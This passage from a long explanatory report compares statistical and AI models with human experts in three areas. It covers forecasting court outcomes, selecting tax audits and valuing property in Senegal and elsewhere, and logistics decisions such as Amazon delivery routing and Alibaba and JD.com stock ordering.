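Some forecasts were much more reliable than others. When the model gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time. Its forecasts of a loss at the same confidence were right 95% of the time. Only about one filing in twenty received a forecast this confident, and many of those may be disputes that a competent lawyer would also find easy to predict, because state courts handle many routine claims, often by companies against people without lawyers, and some defendants never respond.

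#### Why extra information helped so little

A simpler version of the model, which did not use the text, similar cases or the records of judges and law firms, was right on 58% of filings. Adding that information raised accuracy by three percentage points, and the gain came entirely from easier cases.

To sort cases by difficulty, Lera and colleagues calculated the entropy of each forecast:

H = −Σ p ln p

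where p is the probability of each of the three outcomes. A certain forecast has an entropy of 0, and one that gives each outcome a third has the maximum, 1.10. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80.

In the easiest fifteenth of filings, the two versions disagreed 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the hardest fifteenth, they disagreed 45% of the time and were right about equally often. Later filings didn't make predictions more certain, as average entropy among cases of the same final length stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from start to finish.

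Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers sorted the cases. If the full model gives the three outcomes probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, it rates its first choice as barely more likely than the others, so it can't be expected to be right in many disagreements. But those cases remained uncertain even with the extra information. Lera and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which their data can't distinguish between. The law may not determine the answer, so reasonable judges could rule differently, or the answer may depend on private information, such as how convincing a witness will be or what the parties have offered each other. More court records would not remove the first kind of uncertainty, but a lawyer working on the case might know enough to reduce the second.

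Lera and colleagues did not ask lawyers to forecast the same cases, so their study cannot show that the model forecasts better than lawyers do. The researchers cite earlier work in which lawyers were overconfident about their own cases. That is a reason to expect a well-calibrated model to help, but overconfident lawyers may still be good at ranking strong cases above weak ones.

### What settlement removes from the record

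Most studies of court decisions leave out cases that settled, which makes the remaining cases unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. In a simple version of their argument, a dispute goes to trial when

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > total saving from settling

where both estimates are of the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side would save $10,000 by settling. If the plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning and the defendant sees 50%, the plaintiff will accept anything above $50,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they can agree. If the plaintiff's estimate is 80%, the plaintiff wants at least $70,000, and they go to trial.

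The two sides are more likely to disagree too much to settle when the outcome is uncertain, so judgments come disproportionately from hard cases. A model trained only on judgments therefore has the same selective-labels problem as a model trained only on released defendants. It may give poor forecasts for the many new lawsuits that resemble past cases that settled.

The evidence only partly fits the theory. At the Supreme Court, Stiglitz's model gave most cases slightly better than even odds of reversal and rated few as sure to lose, much as Priest and Klein would predict. In ordinary courts, Lera and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least predictable filings. Some very clear cases probably end without a settlement because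 the defendant doesn't respond or the judge dismisses a weak claim. But the pattern is partly artificial, since a forecast split evenly among three outcomes always gives settlement a probability of about a third.

Private settlements also make some outcome labels wrong. If the parties settle and the court's file shows only a dismissal, the researchers' method counts the case as a loss for the plaintiff, who may have received a large payment. Some of the model's forecasts of a loss may therefore be scored as correct even though the plaintiff was paid.

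### When one judge's cases are worth more than everyone's

Pooling cases from many judges assumes that they decide similar cases similarly. Zambrano tested this assumption on child custody appeals in France, where the law lists factors for judges to consider but does not specify their weights. He trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 judges and a general model on rulings by many others. Each model predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both.

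French law forbids anyone to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison. So for this experiment, Zambrano replaced the names with random dictionary words and kept the step that handled names separate from the one that extracted outcomes.

According to the abstract, the best single-judge models outscored a general model trained on 20 to 100 times more cases. The paper's own counts put the ratio at about 15 to 39, with 11,975 rulings in the general data and 308 to 824 in each judge's data. When both were tested on the same judge's cases, the single-judge model beat the general one for all 13 judges with one type of algorithm and for 9 of 13 with each of two others.

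The most striking result is the best single-judge model's score of 92.85 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight, compared with 82.63 for the general model at its best. This result is fragile, since the two scores come from different test cases and the higher one is based on 63 rulings. In a second training run with the same algorithm, that judge's model scored 86.54, while the general model scored 88.59 on the same rulings.

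Siblings may have given the single-judge models a further advantage. The data contain almost two rulings per case, because courts rule on each child separately. If one child's ruling was in the training data and a sibling's was in the test data, the judge's own model had been trained on that family's case, while the general model had not. Zambrano also took the facts from the written judgments, where judges may emphasise whatever supports their decision.

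Even with these weaknesses, the study illustrates a limit on pooling. Suppose that, in a certain kind of case, judges on average place 20% of children with the father, but one judge does so 40% of the time. A pooled model's estimate for this judge will be 20 percentage points too low, no matter how many rulings by other judges it is trained on. Fifty similar rulings by this judge would give an estimate without that bias, with a standard error of about 7 points. A local family lawyer could plausibly see that many, so this kind of expertise does not require more cases than a career provides.

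A model can also combine both sources by starting from the pooled estimate and moving towards the judge's own record as that record grows. Lera and colleagues gave their model the judges' past results and found that these results added little once the model had the facts and similar cases. The kind of case may explain the difference, since Zambrano deliberately chose an area in which judges have unusual freedom.

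### When courts depart from their past

Courts usually follow precedent, so their past decisions are a good guide to future ones, but higher courts can overrule precedent. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion for almost fifty years, then overruled those decisions in 2022. A forecast based on the Court's past abortion rulings would have been wrong. The justices' individual voting records would have been more useful, because the Court's membership had changed.

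A forecast based on justices' past votes would not help a judge decide a case, because a justice's voting habits are not a legal reason for a ruling. Martin and colleagues called their 2002 model "essentially nonlegal" because it ignored statutes, precedents and the Supreme Court's explanations. It also could not predict what rule the Court would announce, which often matters more to lawyers than who wins, because the rule governs later cases. A language model can draft a rule and the reasons for it, but correctly forecasting the winner does not show that its reasoning is sound.

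Forecasts may also change what courts do. Justice Sotomayor said in April 2026 that successful AI forecasts show "we're way too predictable" and that the justices may not be open enough to new ideas (Washington Examiner, *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*). If judges respond by reconsidering their habits, the forecasts will become less accurate.

Stiglitz worries that forecasts could instead help outdated rules survive. The lawsuits most likely to change an outdated rule are ones that would probably lose under it. If lawyers trust the forecasts and settle or drop those cases, courts will have fewer chances to reconsider the rule. The model's forecasts would then stay accurate partly because people had stopped bringing the cases that might have proved them wrong.

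## Tax: choosing audits and valuing property

A tax authority holds a return from every registered taxpayer, but it knows how much tax is owed only where someone has checked. In two experiments with Senegal's tax administration, inspectors did better than a formula at choosing which firms to audit, while formulas did better than officials at valuing property.

### A risk score against Senegal's inspectors

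Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every audit at their discretion. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and the other half was selected by risk score.

The score was a transparent rule that the researchers wrote themselves, not a model trained on past audits. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, explain how they built it. They joined each firm's tax declarations to customs records, government payments and reports from trading partners, then looked for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a conflict between sources, as when a firm declares sales of 50 million francs but customs and government records point to 80 million. An anomaly is an odd figure compared with similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin.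 The total was

score = Σ v_t × w_k × x_kt, summed over warning signs k and years t

where x_kt is the number of points a firm received for sign k in year t, w_k is the weight of that sign and v_t the weight of that year. A discrepancy earned between one and ten points depending on its size. An anomaly earned one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its peers. The researchers chose the weights by judgment. They gave discrepancies more weight, because a low profit may only mean a bad year, and they counted recent years slightly more than older ones.

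The score did not use machine learning, for two reasons. Inspectors needed to understand why it had selected a firm, and the administration had digitised few results of past audits for a model to learn from.

Inspectors chose firms first, without knowing which ones the score would select. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the score's ranking in each tax office. According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the first programme included 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. A computer picked 202 of the short audits at random. Inspectors could tell when neither they nor their managers had chosen a case, but not whether the score or chance had picked it.

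#### How much less evasion the score found

In the latest version of the results, audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The version released in September 2025 estimated that audits chosen by the score uncovered 89% less evasion than audits chosen by inspectors, but the revised estimate is 47%. The revised figure appears in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank posted in January 2026, and in the Bachas and colleagues abstract now listed in the World Bank series. Another working-paper series still lists an abstract with the 89% figure. The World Bank's reviewers, Reyes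 Retana and Smith (2026), reran the code on the restricted data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. So 47% is the figure to use, although the revised abstract does not explain the change.

Earlier versions found no shortfall in the amount of evasion. In 2022 the researchers had incomplete results and compared only audits that inspectors had started. The payments inspectors demanded were statistically equivalent under the two methods. An abstract for a talk by Brockmeyer in April 2024 also reported similar amounts. A few large firms often account for much of the money that audits uncover, so adding or correcting a handful of records might change the estimate substantially.

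Some of the shortfall may reflect which audits inspectors were willing to do. Suppose they carried out 70 of every 100 audits they had chosen themselves and 53 of every 100 selected using the score. Even if every completed audit found the same amount, the score's half of the programme would yield 24% less. In the 2022 data, inspectors preferred large firms, but even among firms of similar size they were less likely to start audits selected using the score. They may also have searched less hard in cases they had not picked. The experiment therefore measures how well the score worked when used by inspectors who had reason to prefer their own choices. An administration needs to know this, but it is a less direct test of how well the score ranked firms.

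Data quality also mattered. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in the records from customs, the treasury and other third parties. In the preliminary results, the score was more likely than inspectors to pick firms with detectable evasion where such records existed, but less likely where they didn't, since discrepancies can't show up with only one source.

#### What machine learning would have added

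The score's failure is weak evidence about trained models, so the researchers separately estimated how well one would have done. According to the *README* for their code (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), they used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This fits the result of an early trial, when the score was being designed, in which a random forest predicted past evasion about as accurately as the hand-made indicators.

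The estimate is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody sent inspectors to the firms the forest would have chosen. It also tests machine learning with a small archive. The value-added tax data covered about 8,000 firms a year, and the 97 inspectors the researchers surveyed included most of those doing audits. That is roughly 80 firms per inspector, and inspectors specialise by sector or area. These records would not give a model vastly more cases than the practitioners had seen, whereas Epic's patient histories do.

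### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on its annual market rental value, the rent it earns or could earn in a year. Officials had little data for estimating this value, because most rental agreements are informal and owners rarely report sales. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) tested an alternative during the country's first digital property tax census, in the region around the capital, Dakar.

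The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with 41,609 plots, into two groups of 47. In one group, officials asked occupants about the rent and used their own judgment if they got no answer or an implausible one. In the other, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence and the state of the cladding. A formula combined these with the building's location and its area in satellite images, and the officials never saw the resulting value. The researchers later applied a second, fully automated formula to the same neighbourhoods, without any of the officials' entries.

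Both formulas had the form

ln(value) = α + β ln(area) + γ × floors + Σ θ_k × x_k + neighbourhood effect

where area is the ground area multiplied by the number of floors and the x_k are the visible features. The automated version leaves out the features. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the value, each term multiplies the value instead of adding to it. A neighbourhood with an effect of 0.7, for example, has properties worth about twice as much as similar ones in a neighbourhood with an effect of zero.

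To train the formulas, the researchers hired licensed property assessors to value 4,916 properties. They then compared the formulas' and the officials' valuations with the assessors' valuations for 2,289 properties in the census, and checked the formulas on held-out data.

| Method | Average error in tests before the census | Gap from assessors' values in the census | Effective tax rate on the most valuable fifth |
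|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | Not tested | Baseline | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' entries | 30.6% | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Fully automated formula | 34.8% | 56% smaller | 6.6% |

By law, the most valuable fifth of properties should have been taxed at 8.6%. On a property with a rental value of 10 million francs, the owner would owe 860,000 francs at that rate, 170,000 at the rate that resulted from officials' judgment and 660,000 at the automated formula's rate. Officials also made the tax regressive, since the least valuable fifth of properties faced a rate of 3.8%, more than double the rate on the most valuable fifth. Owners of similar properties could face very different bills, and which official had visited explained 34% of the variation in the errors.

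The formula with 18 extra features was more accurate in the tests but less accurate in the census. Assessors had recorded the features for the tests, but officials recorded them for the census and made mistakes. They misclassified cladding, for example, according to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study. Location and size already explained most of the variation in value, so the extra features added little, and errors in recording them easily outweighed the benefit.

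The automated formula still used some data collected by people. The satellite images could not show a building's height, so the researchers used the number of floors that the assessors had reported. Their main results held when they left height out, and better images could supply that information.

#### Limited knowledge, not bribes

Officials undervalued expensive homes even when nobody could bribe them, in a test where the researchers showed them photographs of properties and asked for valuations. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the description said its owner was retired, although retired people's homes were not worth less. The researchers estimate that more training, more experience or stricter selection of officials would not have helped much.

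Full automation beat a method in which officials supplied the inputs, but a different division of the work might beat full automation. The officials were less likely than the formulas to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they did better where they met the owner or where tenants were paying rent. If a government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, the researchers recommend using officials' judgment for the cheapest fifth of properties and the automated formula for the rest.

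#### Copying a scarcer expert

The study shows that the formulas reproduce assessors' judgments more closely than the officials do. It cannot show that the formulas are better than assessors, because it uses the assessors' values as its expert labels. The formulas are still valuable to a government that cannot afford to send an assessor to every property, since an assessor's daily fee is ten times an official's. Tax payments came to 35 times the cost of assessment with the automated formula, compared with 8.5 times with officials' judgment.

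A mistake that most assessors shared would pass into both the formula and the test. Knebelmann and colleagues could check the assessors' values only roughly, since only one assessor valued each property and there were few market prices. For properties that tenants rented in full, the values correlated at 0.74 with the rents officials recorded in the census. When the researchers retrained the formulas on values from their own surveys, they were less accurate but still did better than the officials.

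Fewer than 5,000 valuations were enough for the formulas, and a small team of assessors could produce that many. But a person could not easily apply the same weights to 40,000 buildings without getting tired or feeling sorry for a retired owner.

### Why inspectors won and property officials lost

Much of the difference comes from whom the formulas were compared with. The inspectors were permanent staff with experience of particular sectors or areas, and an audit eventually showed them whether their suspicion had been right. Most of the property officials were new to the administration, and all were temporary workers with four days' training. They had no reliable way to find out what a property was worth, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The property formulas might have done worse than the assessors if the two had been compared.

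The training data differed just as much. For the property formulas, the researchers collected valuations of a representative sample of properties, including ones no official had singled out, but before the audit experiment, nobody knew how much tax most firms had evaded. Knebelmann and colleagues make this point and describe the audit formula as closer to a risk score based on international practice.

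Evasion is also harder to predict than rent. A building's area and location explain most of its value, and its owner cannot easily change either. A firm that evades tax tries to make its records look normal. If it learns that the administration compares its sales with customs data, it can declare those sales honestly and inflate its expenses instead. An inspector who has heard that a firm's shop is always crowded has private information that the firm cannot change on its tax form.

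Another difference was that the property formula's valuation could go straight onto the tax roll, while the audit score could only be used to suggest a case, which an inspector then had to open and investigate. An authority could gain little from even an excellent ranking if its staff don't act on it. But because all these differences occurred together, the two experiments cannot show how much each one mattered.

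### Learning from audits chosen at random

For evasion, the closest equivalent to the assessors' representative sample is a set of random audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, conducts these through its National Research Program. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide and to build the formulas that score ordinary returns for audit.

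Random selection avoids the selective-labels problem because inspectors' suspicions don't affect which returns are audited. Among returns with a certain deduction, for example, inspectors might find unpaid tax in 60% of those they chose to audit, while random audits would find it in only 10%.

The IRS deliberately samples some kinds of returns, such as those with high incomes, at a higher rate than others and corrects for this with weights. If it audits 1 in 1,000 of one kind and 1 in 20,000 of another, each audit counts for 1,000 returns in the first case and 20,000 in the second. This works because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, which it doesn't know for returns that an inspector picks on a hunch.

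Many random audits find little or nothing, but each takes up an auditor's time and makes a taxpayer who may be honest spend weeks producing receipts. If an ordinary audit recovered $20,000 on average and a random one $5,000, replacing 10,000 ordinary audits with random ones would cost the government $150 million in revenue. What the tax agency learns may improve many later audits, but that benefit is hard to measure, and the revenue is lost immediately.

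Random audits are also an inefficient way to learn about rare schemes. If 1 return in 2,000 uses a particular tax shelter, 10,000 random audits will include about five cases. An investigator who specialises in that shelter will have seen far more. Senegal's 202 random audits were enough to estimate the overall share of firms that evade tax to within a few percentage points, but far too few to train a model to recognise different kinds of evasion.

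#### What auditors still miss

Even when returns are selected at random, an auditor can miss unpaid tax. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the IRS, so an auditor can verify these easily. Cash takings, foreign accounts and profits that pass through a chain of partnerships are harder to trace, so a record of "no unpaid tax" may mean only that the auditor found none.

Audit records can teach a model to look in the wrong places because auditors find some kinds of evasion more easily than others. Suppose two taxpayers each evade tax on $10,000, one by inventing deductions and the other by hiding cash income. If auditors find 90% of false deductions but only 50% of hidden cash, the records will show $9,000 for the first and $5,000 for the second. A model will learn that people like the first taxpayer evade almost twice as much. More random audits would reinforce this error, because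 auditors would have the same difficulty finding cash. When the IRS estimates the national total, it adds an allowance for income that its auditors probably missed, but this doesn't identify the taxpayers who hid it.

Audit results are thus partly expert labels, because they reflect the auditor's skill as well as the taxpayer's compliance. A model trained on them might choose returns to audit better than any auditor, but it cannot learn to recognise a form of evasion that no auditor has uncovered.

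### AI at the IRS

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 reported by the IRS in August 2022. Most were meant to make the agency more efficient or to improve compliance and detect fraud, and they included tools that help select organisations for audit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 61% were still in development. The IRS does not publicly disclose 65 of the 126, because they are too sensitive or count as research exempt from disclosure.

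More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory had no explanation of how the agency would benefit. IRS officials said the agency had also contracted for several tools to help build criminal cases, but the inventory left them out. Nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency, and the IRS had no process for ensuring that they served its goals.

Staff cuts have made this harder to fix. The IRS's research and statistics group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and the agency had no plan to replace their skills. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but its record suggests that changes may be slow. By December 2025, it had carried out two of the 16 recommendations GAO made in three reports from 2023 and 2024 on estimates of unpaid tax, audits of people claiming refundable credits, and audits of large partnerships.

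The growth in AI tools at the IRS is therefore not evidence that the tools choose audits better than its staff do. Showing that would require a study comparing the money recovered under each method.

### Measured gains in Italy

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues made such a comparison in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, using Italian data on people who run their own businesses. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38% and the amount taxpayers actually paid back by 29%. The second figure is more useful to a government because some of the evaders that audits catch have no money left or successfully dispute the bill.

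Researchers trained the model on returns filed for 2007, 2008 and 2009. Accounting Today's *Machine learning holds promise for tax enforcement* explains that they could follow each return for the five years in which the authorities might audit it. They had no random audits to train on, only cases that officials had chosen, so they designed their method to correct for that selection.

To produce a 38% gain, the tenth of audits that are replaced must find far more than the average audit. If 1,000 audits find an average of €10,000 each, or €10 million in total, a 38% gain is another €3.8 million. The 100 replacement audits would have to supply all of it, so they would need to average at least €38,000, nearly four times the original average. This is possible because a few taxpayers may evade very large sums. But the result then depends on the model being right about the small group it ranks highest,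 where the correction for selective labels matters most.

Italian inspectors did not carry out the replacement audits as part of the study. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that studies of this kind analyse past audits. In Senegal, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits that an algorithm had chosen, and a simulation cannot show whether Italian inspectors would do the same. The proposal keeps 90% of the officials' choices, which might make it easier for them to accept.

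The Italian result looks much better for machine learning than the moderate gain estimated in Senegal. One likely reason is that the Italian researchers had returns and audits for the country's whole population of sole proprietors, while Senegal had few digitised audits. The Italian gain is also measured against officials' weakest choices. Removing audits that were likely to find nothing is easier than outperforming the best inspector on difficult cases, which the study does not show the algorithm could do.

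Even a perfect forecast of what each audit will recover might not identify the best audit. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used Pakistani income tax returns to estimate, for each taxpayer, the revenue an audit would recover immediately, its effect on the taxpayer's later payments, and its cost to the tax authority. If an audit of one trader recovers $8,000 and doesn't change later payments, while an equally costly audit of another recovers $5,000 and leads the trader to pay $1,500 more in each of the next four years, the second audit is worth $3,000 more. An inspector who moves on to the next case may never learn of those later payments, but the tax authority's records will contain them.

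## Logistics: fast feedback and the knowledge of drivers and planners

A delivery company knows by evening which parcels were late, while a tax authority may wait years to find out what an audit achieved. The company's staff also make the same decisions every day, such as how much stock to order and which street to visit first, so its records soon link each decision to a result. Quick feedback helps people too, and by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a driver who works the same streets for years should become skilled. A model in logistics therefore has good training data but competes with skilled people.

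Companies can also try two policies side by side. Suppose a new policy reduces late deliveries from 5% to 4.5%. By the sample-size rule used earlier for death rates, detecting that change takes about 29,000 parcels per group. A company that delivers 60,000 parcels a day could fill both groups in one day, though in practice it would need somewhat more parcels because those in the same van tend to be late together.

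Some policies are harder to compare by splitting the work between them, since two programs cannot easily control the same robots at once. *SOAR* (2026) describes a seven-day test in which a new scheduling program ran a real warehouse while rival programs handled the same orders in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the building. Differences in the orders therefore cannot affect the comparison, but errors in the simulation could favour one side.

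### What companies learn and what they compute

Much of what a logistics program does better than a person requires no past cases. A company uses records to estimate travel times, future demand and its drivers' habits, and an optimisation program then searches for the best plan given those estimates. For a delivery route, it looks for the order of stops with the lowest total travel time.

There are about 10^258 ways to order 148 stops. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) found the fastest order for each of 1,107 real routes, which averaged about 148 stops, in 20 seconds or less per route on a laptop. No driver could do this, but the program's advantage comes from calculation, not from experience of earlier deliveries. That experience matters when a good driver would choose a different route from the one calculated to be fastest.

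### Learning from Amazon's drivers

In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran a contest to learn from such drivers. Amazon's software planned the routes, but drivers often departed from the plan because they knew where to park, when traffic was bad and which stops to serve together. Amazon released 6,112 past routes from 17 depots, including the order in which drivers made the stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final.

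Cook and colleagues, who won, took the 1,107 drivers' routes that Amazon rated highly and that had no failed deliveries, and compared them with the fastest possible routes. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer, with an estimated travel time of 204 minutes instead of 181. The drivers may not have wasted those 23 minutes, because the estimates leave out things such as the search for a parking space, and a route that ignores how the van was loaded may add time at every stop.

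The contest therefore scored entries by how closely they matched what drivers had done on 3,072 hidden routes. The score multiplied two measures of difference, one based on the stops' positions in the sequence and the other also on the travel times between them. A perfect copy scored 0. The table gives the winners' own later results on the 1,107 routes.

| How the program ordered the stops | Score |
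|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with some of the zone order taken from one similar past route | 0.033 |
| All the winners' rules | 0.020 |
| Fastest route that follows the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

Amazon divides delivery areas into small zones, and a typical route has about 20. The fastest route and the driver's route differed mainly in the order of the zones, which the winners had to predict. For each new route, their program found the past route from the same depot that had the most zones in common with it, favoring highly rated routes, and copied parts of that route's zone order. The program also used a pattern in the zone codes. Drivers often went up one row of zones and back down the next, for example visiting 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D and then 2.3C, 2.2C and 2.1C.

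On the hidden routes, the winning program scored 0.0248, compared with 0.0353 for the runner-up. It did not use a neural network, and it trained in 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed. Combining several similar past routes worked no better than using the best match. A large archive helped the program find that match, but the program did not have to detect a weak pattern across thousands of cases.

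It isn't clear whose knowledge the program learned. The drivers had started from routes that Amazon planned but did not disclose, so Cook and colleagues could not tell how much of the zone order came from the drivers rather than the planning software. Knowledge about parking more clearly comes from drivers, but it concerns particular streets, and few streets appeared more than once in the data. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) similarly concludes that past routes reveal recurring patterns among zones but not among individual stops.

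The contest could not show that a program routes better than drivers, because it treated the drivers' routes as the correct answers and counted any improvement on them as an error. Drivers had missed the promised delivery time at 647 of about 163,000 stops. When the winners added a rule that penalised late arrivals, their score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.

Later researchers have used the same data to address some of these weaknesses. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) infers the costs that would explain drivers' choices. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the contest for ignoring the total cost of a route, and balances that cost against drivers' preferences. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) extracts human-readable decision rules that predict new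 routes better than a model that learns only the travel costs between pairs of stops.

### Amazon's model of robot traffic

Amazon announced in June 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that DeepFleet, a new AI model, would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* also reports a 10% gain in efficiency. Neither account explains what Amazon compared DeepFleet with or how it measured the gain.

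*DeepFleet* (2025) tests only how well four versions of the model predict robots' movements. Amazon's researchers kept seven days of data from seven warehouse floors out of training and had each version forecast the next 60 seconds. The best version overall, trained on about 5 million robot-hours, predicted paths that were off by an average of 8.7 metres after an adjustment for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4%.

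Amazon knows the rules its robots follow, so it could in principle simulate their movements. According to Amazon Science, simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, while a trained model can forecast the traffic quickly. No dispatcher could make such detailed forecasts, but the model replaces simulation more than it replaces a dispatcher's judgment.

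### Ordering stock at Alibaba and JD.com

Two Chinese retailers have published results with clearer baselines. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides how much stock to order for Alibaba's shopping site Tmall. Since October 2025 the model has covered more than a million product-warehouse combinations. A planner who spent one minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work to go through them once.

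The researchers combined learning with a rule from classical inventory theory:

order = max(target − stock on hand or on its way, 0)

A neural network learns the target stock level from information such as recent sales, forecasts and coming promotions. A built-in rule then subtracts the stock on hand or on the way, so if the target is 500 units and the warehouse has 320, the order is 180. A second rule ties orders to the size of demand. Without the two rules, the same learning method left products out of stock on an extra 10.1% of days in tests on past data. In the time available, the network had not learned from the records alone what inventory theorists already knew.

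The records also have a gap, much like the selective labels problem. If a shop sells its last eight umbrellas by noon, the records don't show how many more it could have sold that afternoon. A model trained on sales alone would learn to order too few. Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time the product ran out.

In a pilot in July 2024, the new model managed 10% of imported products. Compared with the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and the average time a unit spent in stock fell by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked these products because their stock was badly managed, and unusually bad results often improve without any intervention. After a wider launch in April 2025, the researchers simulated what the previous algorithms would have done that month. Compared with that simulation, the new model cut time in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic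 ones, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates the saving at 13.3 million yuan a year.

In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a new model alongside JD.com's existing algorithm for 30 days in September 2025. The new model managed 331 snack products, and similar products under the old algorithm served as controls. Holding costs were 30% lower under the new model, but the gap was smaller after the researchers allowed for differences that had existed a year earlier. Since then, holding costs had risen by 3.7% for the new model's products and by 22.05% for the controls, a difference of about 18 percentage points.

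Managers chose which products the new model would handle, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The products may also have competed with each other. If the new model kept one brand of dried beef in stock, customers might have bought it instead of a control brand. The control brand would then have stayed in the warehouse longer, making the old algorithm look worse.

### When staff override the algorithm

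Both retailers compared one algorithm with another. Experiments on overrides come closer to measuring what practitioners know because they test whether results improve when staff can change an algorithm's decision.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a program's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because newer parts have little sales history, so what merchants have heard from suppliers or customers adds more information.

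*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers improved on the model when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. Like the bail judges who overrode an algorithm, the managers had useful private information but did not always use it well.

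A company can respond by dividing the work differently. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the car-parts retailer's buyers could choose which products to stock while the algorithm decides how many go to each store. The buyers would still use what they know about new products, but could no longer adjust quantities that the algorithm sets better.

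Overrides can also show that an algorithm's instructions are hard to follow. At Alibaba's warehouses, a program tells packers which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied why packers ignored it. According to an earlier version of the paper, they did so for 5.8% of packages. Some packers had information the program lacked and found a better solution. Others took a larger box to avoid a complicated arrangement, which took extra time.

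The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to larger boxes, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the new program or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence of a real gain than those from Tmall or JD.com. The researchers used the packers' decisions as information about how people work, without assuming the decisions were right.

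### Rare disruptions and narrow targets

Port closures and pandemics are much harder to learn from than late parcels. A closed port may delay thousands of products, but the records of those delays still cover only one closure. Alibaba aims to retrain its model about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which will usually include no such event. Xie and colleagues warn that a model trained on fixed delivery times may keep too little stock if actual delivery times become highly random.

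A planner has seen few port closures either, but can read about a strike, call suppliers and order early, before any delay appears in the records. A long disruption eventually produces training data. During the COVID-19 shortages, an earlier Alibaba system mainly dealt with suppliers who delivered less than it had ordered. But once supplies recover, a model trained on the previous 90 days may keep ordering as if the shortage continued.

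Smaller changes can also reduce performance. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026) took settings tuned for 300 robots on one warehouse map and tested them under other conditions. A method that kept adjusting its settings moved 5.0% more goods on average than the fixed settings did.

Companies with fast feedback are also tempted to optimise whatever they can measure quickly. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI agents rewrote a robot-planning program to suit one warehouse and raised its throughput by 22% to 60% in simulation. The agents optimised only for throughput, and the researchers did not measure whether the changes delayed individual tasks, used more energy or wore out the robots.

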